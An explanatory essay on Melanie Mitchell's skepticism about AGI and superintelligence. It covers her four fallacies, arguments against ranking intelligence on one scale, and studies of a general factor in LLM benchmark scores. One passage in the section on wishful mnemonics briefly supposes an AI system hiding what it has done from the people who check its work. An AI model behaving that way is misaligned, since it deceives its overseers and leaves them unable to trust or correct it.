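# Melanie Mitchell's doubts about superintelligence and a single scale of intelligence

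## What are Mitchell's four fallacies, and how have they held up since 2021?

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico that studies complex systems. She was teaching high-school mathematics when she read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about how a mind can arise from brain cells that don't have minds themselves, and decided to go into artificial intelligence. She described her doctoral project under Hofstadter in an April 2021 Quanta Magazine interview, *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*. It was a program called Copycat that solved analogy puzzles about strings of letters, such as "ABC is to PQR as ABD is to what?" (Most people would answer PQS.) Hofstadter thought analogy was the heart of intelligence. Mitchell has kept part of this view, and expects anyone who has really learned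 something to be able to use it in a new situation. Her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* explained the field, and her reservations about it, to general readers.

Much of the argument since then has been about large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text, such as those behind chatbots. Several companies that develop them are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human mental ability, though people dispute what would count. Superintelligence means a machine that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of mental work. Mitchell suspects that many forecasts of AGI or superintelligence rest on mistaken ideas of what intelligence is.

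Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, used that suspicion to explain a cycle of optimism and disappointment nearly as old as the field. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Two years later Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Funding followed, but the results disappointed, and in the 1970s the funding dried up in what people came to call an "AI winter". Expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, revived interest in the early 1980s, but another winter had set in by the end of the decade. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. She argues that four fallacies make each advance look closer to the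 goal than it is, and in 2021 she thought the cycle would probably continue.

No AI winter has come since 2021. One prediction that Mitchell quoted as an example of optimism has turned out to be partly too cautious. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that computer programs would do almost everything "within decades", including making new scientific discoveries, and it took them five years to make new mathematical discoveries.

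The paper's opening example, self-driving cars, has had a more mixed history. In 2016 *Business Insider* predicted 10 million of them by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within a year. Neither happened. Mitchell explained why to Quanta Magazine. A human driver will stop for a cinderblock and drive over a tumbleweed, and there is no end to the things that might turn up in a road. Engineers had to decide how sure the car should be of an obstacle before it braked. With a low threshold, the car kept stopping for nothing and other drivers ran into the back of it, but with a high one it might hit somebody, as an Uber test car did in Arizona.

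Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator's data showing that its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, though nearly half the miles carried no passenger. The cars still drive only within areas set by the company, but it keeps expanding them. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one week's additions in late October. The forecasters were wrong by years, and Mitchell was right that the problem was harder than they thought, but so far the difficulty has delayed driverless cars rather than prevented them. She had attributed it to the general knowledge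 that human drivers bring to the road. Either the cars have acquired enough of that knowledge or they need less of it than she supposed.

### Narrow and general intelligence

The first fallacy is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that success at any one task counts as a step toward it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He illustrated it with his brother Stuart's comparison to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress toward landing on the moon. Mitchell found that people had described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, the LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, as such steps. She and Dreyfus both identify common sense as the obstacle that such claims overlook.

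Her favorite evidence at the time was that machines could not transfer what they had learned. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built a system that played the Atari game Breakout far better than people. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, a change a human player would hardly notice, the system could no longer play. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the system had learned patterns of pixels without ever learning what a paddle was.

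GPT-3 now looks like a poor choice of example. Its successors converse, translate, write software and prove theorems. Most of that progress came from the same method of predicting text, though developers have since added training that rewards good answers. One critic anticipated this. Mitchell's paper had a rough reception on Reddit's machine-learning forum, but got a more patient reading in *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* (2021), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI. The reviewer argued that if chess amounts to 0.001 percent of general intelligence and GPT-3 to 1 percent, then GPT-3 is two orders of magnitude short of general intelligence and three beyond chess, which puts it nearer to general intelligence than to a chess program. The reviewer admits that the percentages are made up, but the idea behind them has held up better than Mitchell's.

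The reviewer also objected that narrow work generalizes more than Mitchell allows, since DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which plays Go, to MuZero, which mastered a range of games. Mitchell has a good answer, which is that DeepMind's engineers reused the method to train a new system. AlphaGo itself transferred nothing to other games, whereas a person who has learned checkers uses some of that knowledge in chess.

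That answer does not work for LLMs, and Mitchell does not use it. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, who had interviewed her in 2021, did so again in July 2026 for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). He asked whether her old remark about transfer was still true. She replied that the Atari player was a different kind of model, and that LLMs have trained on everything, so "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything". She added that she did not know how to talk about transfer for such models, particularly in mathematics, because outsiders cannot tell which problems resemble something in the training data.

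This reply is fair, but it removes much of the support for her first fallacy. If a machine can get breadth by training on everything, a failure to transfer does not prevent breadth. LLMs refute the strong version of her claim, that a narrow system can never be a step toward a much more general one, because GPT-3 plainly was. The weaker version still holds that superb performance at one task reveals little about what will come next until somebody knows how the machine does it. People who saw the beginnings of general intelligence in Deep Blue did get that wrong.

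### Easy things and hard things

The second fallacy is to judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it feels to a person. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, summarized the correction as "easy things are hard". The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at perception and movement, which is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined the parts of the brain that see and move over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer, and that people do not notice the work the older parts do.

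Mitchell thought experts kept forgetting this. Simon had claimed that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, roughly the time it takes to recognize one's mother. In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging of domains, Mitchell asked for whom it was challenging. The psychologist Gary Marcus had pointed out that charades, which children play, was much harder for machines than Go, and she agreed that the acting, language and understanding of other minds it requires were far beyond any AI of the day. She also listed making sense of a scene, holding a conversation and walking down a crowded sidewalk as hard for machines, and said that chess, Go, translation and complex mathematical problems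 had come more easily to them.

Conversation has since become easy for machines. Charades has perhaps become half easy, since machines can now handle the language but still need a body for the acting. This counts against Mitchell's list of tasks that are hard for machines, but it may not count against Moravec. Speech evolved much more recently than sight or balance, so on an evolutionary account machines should have mastered it sooner. The supply of data probably matters as much, because people have written down an enormous amount of conversation but recorded very little of what their muscles do on a sidewalk.

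In mathematics, Mitchell's list did much better than most people's intuitions. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear around mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in the subject. That month an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026). Erdős believed that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane grows only slightly faster than n. Over the summer one could still argue, as *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* did, that the models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians.

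Then on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) recounts that he had worked it out with Claude, Anthropic's LLM. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how its members checked the proof over the following day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

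Mitchell's recorded reaction comes from July, between the Erdős result and the Riemann proof. Asked what had surprised her most, she told Quanta Magazine "I never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images would bring AI this far. She was willing to call it creative to combine two unexpected parts of mathematics successfully. It also reminded her of EURISKO, an old discovery program by Douglas Lenat that combined ideas by the hundred. Most of its output was junk, and a person had to search through it for anything interesting. She wondered how much of that was happening here, and how the model figured out that it was on the right path. A checker like Lean offers part of an answer, since it can reject false steps without a person's help. It doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving, but that wasn't necessary here because Erdős and Riemann had chosen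 the questions long ago.

She also asked whether success in pure mathematics means that machines are on their way to taking over everything, or whether it is more like 1997, when Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov and not much followed in other fields. She leaned toward the Deep Blue comparison. She said physics is full of open-ended questions that nobody has formulated well and that don't end in anything like a proof. She also did not think that a machine solving all of Erdős's problems would give the average person reason to fear for their job.

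The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker than it sounds, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general assistant that also holds conversations and writes software. Her remark about proofs is stronger. In mathematics, a machine can check easily and with certainty whether it has succeeded, which isn't possible in most work. By that reasoning, the results of 2026 should carry over well to fields with quick and reliable checks, most obviously programming, and more slowly to the rest.

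The LessWrong reviewer accepted Moravec's paradox but thought it beside the point, because machine-learning researchers had already absorbed it. Ng's rule of thumb, only five years old when Mitchell wrote, suggests that not all of them had. She also had reason to raise the paradox again in July 2026, when many people were treating proofs as the highest form of intelligence and drawing conclusions about the abilities they ranked lower. Still, the paradox should reassure skeptics less than it tends to. If machines most easily learn to do what people find hardest, they could transform mathematics, and perhaps much other research, well before they can clear a table.

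### Wishful mnemonics

The third fallacy concerns what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", which are flattering names for parts of a program. In 1976 he complained about programmers who named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He said such a programmer is begging the question and may fool many people, especially himself. McDermott advised him to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he could convince anybody that G0034 understands something.

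Mitchell found wishful mnemonics, terms that describe machines as if they had human abilities, throughout AI. Neural networks are named after brains but resemble them only loosely, and machine learning systems often can't apply what they have learned to new situations, as people expect a learner to do. An IBM executive said that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, said that the program "thought it would win" only toward the end of a match. Researchers also name tests after human abilities. Machines outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and a headline announced that Microsoft's model had outperformed humans at understanding language. But the test covered a narrow version of that skill, and models could often pass such tests by relying on accidental cues.

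The LessWrong reviewer liked this part of the argument best, but with a reservation. The reviewer argued that specialists can translate "AlphaGo's goal" into a statement about which policy minimizes the program's loss (the error that training tries to reduce), so the harm comes when such talk reaches the public, and the solution is better reporters. Mitchell had already addressed this objection in the paper, warning that the shorthand can shape how experts think without their noticing. Her position is stronger, if only because reporters were repeating benchmark names that researchers had chosen.

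The third fallacy warns about language and makes no forecast, so events cannot refute it, but they can change which words deserve suspicion. McDermott held the programmer guilty only "until proven innocent", and some of the suspect wording can now be defended. It was wishful to say that Watson read medical texts, but it is less so to say that an LLM has read a contract when it can answer questions about the contract that nobody prepared in advance. How far such answers amount to understanding is a separate question.

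Mitchell now objects to stronger words. She complained to Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that prominent people describe AI systems as sentient, devious and scheming, and that politicians believe them and make policy on it. McDermott's test is useful here too, but it does not always support her. If a system hides what it has done from the people who check its work, calling the behavior G0034 removes the suggestion of malice but leaves the checkers with the same problem. The LessWrong reviewer, who takes that problem seriously, thought it only becomes interesting once researchers stop picturing the system as a person. This follows Mitchell's advice, though she might not have chosen to use it this way.

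### Intelligence and the body

The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell traced it to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1976 that a machine for manipulating symbols has all that general intelligence requires. She also saw it in estimates of how much hardware would match a brain. A 2020 report concluded that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and Mitchell remarked that this assumes no body is needed. She contrasted the fallacy with embodied cognition, the theory that concepts depend on perception, action and emotion. Neuroscientists find that the circuits for thinking have many links to those for sensing and moving, and linguists find that people talk about abstract things in bodily metaphors, such as grasping an idea. Mitchell suggested that intelligence, emotion, desire and common sense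 may form a single, inseparable system. She used this to argue against the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagine a superintelligence pursuing a foolish goal.

Mitchell had made a milder version of this claim in March 2021, at a workshop in Santa Fe. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, summarize a version of her talk with five fallacies, one of which is the belief in a "pure" intelligence, free of biases and goals of its own. In that version she claims only that a brain is hard to understand apart from its body and surroundings, not that anything beyond the brain produces intelligence. But the summary also lists as a mistake the belief that machine learning can extract common sense from data without much interaction with the world. LLMs have made that harder to defend, because they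 have picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge without physically handling anything.

The LessWrong reviewer considered this the weakest of the four fallacies. Even if the body does some of our thinking, the reviewer argued, a machine would only need more computing power, by a factor of 2, 10 or at most 100, and more hardware will provide it. A commenter thought even this overstated the body's contribution. The commenter estimated that the brain holds 344 terabytes, assuming 86 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and four bytes per connection, and argued that holding up three fingers to count adds a negligible amount.

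The best answer to both is a defense of embodiment from the same discussion, which holds that a body lets a learner run experiments. A baby who pushes a block one way and then another, with everything else unchanged, gets a clean comparison of cause and effect, and thousands of hours of video of other people pushing blocks may never supply one as clean. On this account, the body matters as a source of data, which more computing power does not replace.

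Mitchell's present view is close to that. In March 2026 she told Riley that she was "agnostic" on whether intelligence needs a body, though she was sure that having one makes learning more efficient. She also doubted that LLMs yet have the kind of world model, an internal picture of how things work, needed to cope with novelty. Her agnosticism about the body is a considerable step back from 2021, when she listed the disembodied view as a fallacy.

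The reviewer also objected that Mitchell had committed her own third fallacy by treating human traits as traits of intelligence in general. People may be unable to reason without emotion and bias, but that does not mean nothing can. And if a machine did need human biases, it could easily acquire them, since systems that learn from human data pick them up by default and a whole field of research tries to remove them. Her best reply, in the workshop report, is that it would be hasty to dismiss curiosity, imitation and cooperation as quirks of human design, because any general intelligence might need something like them. That caution is reasonable, but it gives little reason to think a general intelligence would need them.

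Mathematics also bears on this question. In July, Mitchell brought up George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez in a conversation with Strogatz. They trace mathematical ideas to metaphors and think that having a body is an important part of understanding them. Four months later Claude, a model without a body, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their view is still defensible, because Claude learned its mathematics from people who had counted on their fingers and paced out distances, and their writing may have passed on what they learned that way. The proof shows that a learner doesn't need a body of its own, but no model trained on human writing can show whether a learner needs teachers who have bodies.

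## Why does Mitchell doubt that intelligence can be ranked on one scale?

The four fallacies are about how people misjudge particular machines. In March 2024 Mitchell turned to the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a *Science* essay, *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*. She wrote that companies and governments were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would bring, while researchers still disagreed about whether the term meant anything coherent.

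### The 2024 essay

Mitchell's first complaint is that the definition of general intelligence in AI has changed. The founders of AI wanted machines that could do everything people do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising one that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and have a fight. Researchers managed to build only narrow systems, so in the early 2000s some of them coined the term AGI to revive the old ambition. But a program that answers questions proved much easier to make than a robot that folds laundry, and the definition narrowed as a result. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and Mitchell points out that "most" allows the company to exclude physical jobs. She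 told the radio program Science Friday that ChatGPT is not going to fix your plumbing or reroof your house.

Leaving out the tasks that are hardest for machines makes the goal easier to reach, and "human-level" then no longer refers to everything a human can do. Narrowing the term isn't dishonest, because a machine that did all of a country's office work would matter enormously even if it couldn't hold a wrench.

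She also objects to the view, held by many AI researchers, that intelligence is an individual agent's power to optimize. On this view, a more intelligent agent achieves more of whatever goal it is given. Engineers do train systems to optimize for goals, such as AlphaGo to win at Go and GPT-4 to predict the next word. If intelligence is this kind of power, it is easy to imagine a machine with a thousand times as much. According to Mitchell, people who study human and animal minds see intelligence as a mixture of general and specialized abilities that depend on a body and a society and mostly suit the niche in which a species evolved. She thinks that understanding other people, cooperating with them and learning from them probably contribute much more to a person's success than "optimization power" does. So she denies that anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale and turn it up or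 down at will.

Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a LessWrong post about a debate between the two, suggests that Russell meant a capacity to influence the future in pursuit of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to "friendly aliveness". That description is a little unkind, but Mitchell does count social understanding as part of intelligence, and Russell does not. In April 2026 she said in the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks".

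Mitchell writes that "most cognitive scientists would agree" in rejecting a single scale of intelligence, but she cites no survey, so it is unclear how many would go as far as she does. In the same sentence of her essay, she admits that cognitive science has no rigorous definition of general intelligence and no consensus on how far people have it. Each speaker at the 2021 workshop that Millhouse and colleagues reported on had their own understanding of the word "intelligence."

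*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews a large body of research on the other side. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists have since found the same thing in nearly every set of tests and every population they have tried. The common factor, which they call g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores, and it predicts how they will do at school and at work. Versions of g from quite different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Many psychologists therefore rank people on something close to a single scale, and the ranking is useful.

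The rest of Mitchell's description is easier to defend. John Carroll's standard survey of this research put g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it and narrower ones below those. This is fairly close to her mixture of the general and the specialized. Psychologists also disagree about what g is. Some think it is a real capacity, such as the speed of the brain. Others think it only summarizes the scores, and appears because different tests draw on overlapping sets of small mental processes or because abilities help one another develop. Mitchell would probably find wide agreement that intelligence has many parts, but not that a single number is useless for comparing people.

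In March 2026 Mitchell extended the social part of her argument, telling Riley that people are not very general as individuals and that their generality comes more from their "social embedding". A surgeon who needs a contract, for example, calls a lawyer. If she is right, the usual comparison between one machine and one person leaves out most of what makes people capable. But counting that social support doesn't obviously favor people, because LLMs learn from what society has written down and can use many of its tools. Krakauer, Mitchell's colleague in Santa Fe, compares testing a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write.

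Xu (2024), a doctoral student at Temple University who supports AGI, replied to the essay in Chinese two days after it appeared. In *Response to “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence”*, Xu argues that "general" only ever meant "general-purpose", rather than built for one job, and that AGI should not be confused with superintelligence. Xu grants that what an individual can do depends on its body and experience, but says a system can rely on specialized knowledge in every field and still have a general way of acquiring it. Xu also defends leaving the body out of the definition, since a concept meant to cover people, animals, groups and perhaps aliens must ignore biological detail.

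Xu overstates Mitchell's position by saying she believes machines cannot be intelligent. Mitchell reported only that many researchers doubt whether a disembodied machine could capture human cognition. Xu's point about learning is still a good one, because it gives "general" a clear meaning without any scale. A child born anywhere can learn the local language, so the capacity to learn is general even though the resulting skill is specialized.

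### A formula for intelligence

Others have tried to construct the scale. Mitchell's essay quotes a definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing the next action based on everything it has seen so far. Each μ is an environment, any world a computer could simulate that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) is larger for simpler environments. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program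 has a weight of about a millionth. Adding up the weighted rewards gives Υ(π), a single number for every possible agent, so any two minds can be ranked if the formula is right.

Nobody can calculate the number, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. A computer with chess built in needs only a very short program to simulate a chess opponent, while another computer needs a long one. Legg and Hutter have to pick a reference machine, and their theory provides no basis for the choice. Changing the machine alters K by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two machines, but K is an exponent in the weight given to each world, so a 100-bit translator can change that weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

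Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed how serious this problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, even one of never doing anything, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as you like. Meanwhile AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a perfectly intelligent agent, can score close to the minimum if it was designed for one reference machine and judged by another. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. A defender could reply that sensible people would choose a simple machine with nothing odd built in, and that such machines might mostly give similar scores. That may be true, but the defence would then rest on a hope about people's choices rather than a theorem about intelligence, so the mathematics supports Mitchell on this point.

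### Ranking without a scale

The same difficulty arises with just three abilities. Suppose a person and two machines get these invented scores out of 100.

| | Person | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 40 | 95 | 95 |
| Prose | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Household repair | 90 | 20 | 95 |
| Average with equal weights | 63.3 | 65 | 90 |
| Average with repair counted double | 70 | 53.75 | 91.25 |

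With equal weights, the first machine is slightly more intelligent than the person. The person takes the lead once repair counts about 7 percent more than each of the other two, and is well ahead if repair counts double. Mathematicians and plumbers might reasonably choose different weights, and no experiment could show which of them was right.

The phrase "smarter than humans" can still mean something, as the second machine shows. It beats the person at all three tasks, so it comes out ahead under any weighting, a relation called dominance. Dominance requires no common unit for proofs and plumbing because it compares proofs only with proofs and repairs only with repairs.

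In a 2019 article in The Salt Lake Tribune, Mitchell quoted Nick Bostrom's requirement that a superintelligence be much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the phrase "virtually all domains of interest". Mitchell told Science Friday that superintelligence means AI "better than humans across the board". None of these definitions requires a single scale of intelligence, so showing that no such scale exists would not show that superintelligence is impossible or that the word is meaningless.

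"Virtually all" allows exceptions, and wherever there is an exception the weights given to each ability matter again, though much less. If a machine leads by 10 points on 99 abilities and trails by 50 on the hundredth, that last ability has to count about twenty times as much as each of the others before the person comes out ahead. Somebody must also choose which abilities to list. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates any other across every environment a computer can simulate, because for any behavior, however foolish, some environment rewards it. Dominance is therefore always relative to a list of abilities. A machine can dominate people on a list of "cognitive tasks" and still be unable to fix a leaking sink, so Mitchell is right to watch what people leave off the list.

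### One factor in the test scores

Although nothing guarantees it, a single number might describe machines' abilities well if those abilities rise and fall together, and in LLMs they mostly do. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed a public leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026, using the 96 entries that had scores on all twelve benchmarks (standard tests). Each entry was one model at one setting of reasoning effort, and the benchmarks covered academic knowledge, coding, following instructions and imitations of paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and one component accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores. The four benchmarks of paid work did not form a separate factor by the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

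Other recent studies report similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 LLMs on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent. Researchers agree less about how many smaller factors there are. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes one study of 29 LLMs that found three factors and another that found two. Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight, and they warn that the analogy between LLMs and human test-takers is mathematical rather than cognitive.

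Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, publishes a single scale based on this pattern. Its capabilities index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, which is the problem of weights again. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component in its data accounts for only about half the variation. A much weaker second component separates models that are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Most of the first kind were versions of Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness".

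The same article offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way. The article treats the Claude models' profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding had not also made the models exceptional at mathematics. A later Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so that weakness didn't last, but this could have happened in either world.

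The general factor partly reflects the passage of time, because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Zhu adjusted for release dates, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though with so few models the real drop could be zero. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models and five benchmarks, and the factor's share of total variation fell from 90 to 77 percent. Most of the factor remained after both adjustments, so even among models released around the same time, those that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others.

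Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening. It explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 percent among those released in the following six months. He attributes the drop to companies starting to specialize, though each group had only seven models. He also argues that the factor hides trade-offs, because once he removed it, the remaining correlations between benchmarks were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. This is weak evidence, because removing the factor would produce nearly the same average even without trade-offs. If five benchmarks contribute about equally to a common factor, whatever is left after removing it must roughly cancel out, and five equally variable quantities that cancel out have an average correlation of −0.25.

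None of these studies can settle whether people and machines belong on one scale, because a correlation describes how the members of one group differ from each other. For example, three people might score 30, 40 and 50 at proof and 80, 85 and 90 at repair, while three machines score 85, 90 and 95 at proof and 10, 15 and 20 at repair. Within each group the two abilities correlate perfectly, so one number can rank all the members. But every machine beats every person at proof and loses to every person at repair, so no single ranking of all six is right for both abilities.

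Something like this has happened with real tests. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and can do little more than guess at graduate-level science questions, while many LLMs have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. An index that agreed with both results would have to put people both above and below those models. The best models of 2026 have roughly caught up with the average person on the puzzles too. This brings dominance closer, at least for questions that a person can answer at a desk, but it doesn't restore the single scale.

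### Strange intelligence and general intelligence

Two papers published in February 2026 start from similar doubts about scales and thresholds but reach very different conclusions about today's machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, reject what they call the linear model, in which AI climbs from narrow to human-level to superhuman. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. But they deny that there is any principled way to list those goals and environments or to weigh them against each other. One model of intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible model would give it a quite different score.

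Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. Mitchell made a similar point in July 2026, when she told Quanta Magazine that AI learns and reasons so differently from people that many call it an alien kind of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a high IQ test score doesn't prove that a machine has broad abilities, and that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that it lacks them, just as optical illusions don't prove that people are stupid. The point about mistakes should make skeptics, including Mitchell, more cautious, although a failure like the Breakout player's is stronger evidence than an odd mistake because it revealed what the system had learned.

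Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that broad but uneven systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything, because machines and people are built so differently. This doesn't follow from their case against the linear model. The second machine in the table could have a very strange profile, with a million at proof and only 95 at repair, and still be better than the person at both. Whether machines will keep some weaknesses relative to people is an engineering question. They mention everyday vision and manual dexterity, which are reasonable candidates for lasting weaknesses, but not long ago conversation would have been one too.

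Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They use a common definition of AGI, close to Hassabis's, which requires competence at nearly every kind of mental work people do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but argue that people can recognize clear cases without one, for example that a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they look for breadth across fields and real competence within them, and sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad, and revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. They placed LLMs in the first two. Nine months later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis gave one LLM a good claim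 to the third, at least in mathematics.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues ask only whether LLMs are broad and competent enough to count as generally intelligent, which does not require a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call that a matter of degree and drop the label "general intelligence." Mitchell's essay also leaves open the possibility that LLMs are generally intelligent. If intelligence has many parts, a machine can have enough of them to be called "general" while lacking several that people have.

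Philosophers raised further objections in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as biased toward humans. These positions are inconsistent, and they are an example of the shrinking definition that Mitchell complained about. Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behavior. He argued that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers, but only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. That is true of a table, but people can fill one only with answers they already have, and nobody has a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

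Maudlin's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a conversation or an exam may be good evidence of intelligence in a person but weaker evidence in a machine that engineers have built to do well at it. He compares this to judging whether the fruit in a grocery store is real. A glance is normally enough, but not for a shopper who knows that many people have spent years making things that look like fruit.

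## Do high test scores show that a machine understands?

Mitchell shares Maudlin's worry about exams, and since 2023 she has tried to test it experimentally. She began by surveying the disagreement. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a field split almost evenly. In a 2022 poll of 480 language researchers, 51 percent said that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense.

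Those who thought LLMs understood language pointed out that the models wrote fluently, matched people on tests of language understanding, and got better as developers made them bigger. The other side answered that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning, because they had no experience of the world. An LLM can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. On this view, people who see understanding in a chatbot have fallen for the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s program that fooled its users in the same way.

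Mitchell and Krakauer themselves distinguished two ways of succeeding. People understand through concepts, compact mental models of things, events and causes that let them predict, explain, and imagine how things might have gone otherwise. LLMs seemed to succeed by using more statistical correlations than anyone can picture. Mitchell and Krakauer compared human understanding to the progress of astronomy from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Newton's short account of gravity. They thought the LLMs of the time mostly lacked the abilities that concepts bring. But they also asked whether enough correlations might produce the same abilities, and whether relying on them should then still be called a shortcut. They suggested that AI had perhaps created "new modes of understanding", suited to problems with much recorded knowledge, while human understanding would do better where data are scarce and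 causes are clear.

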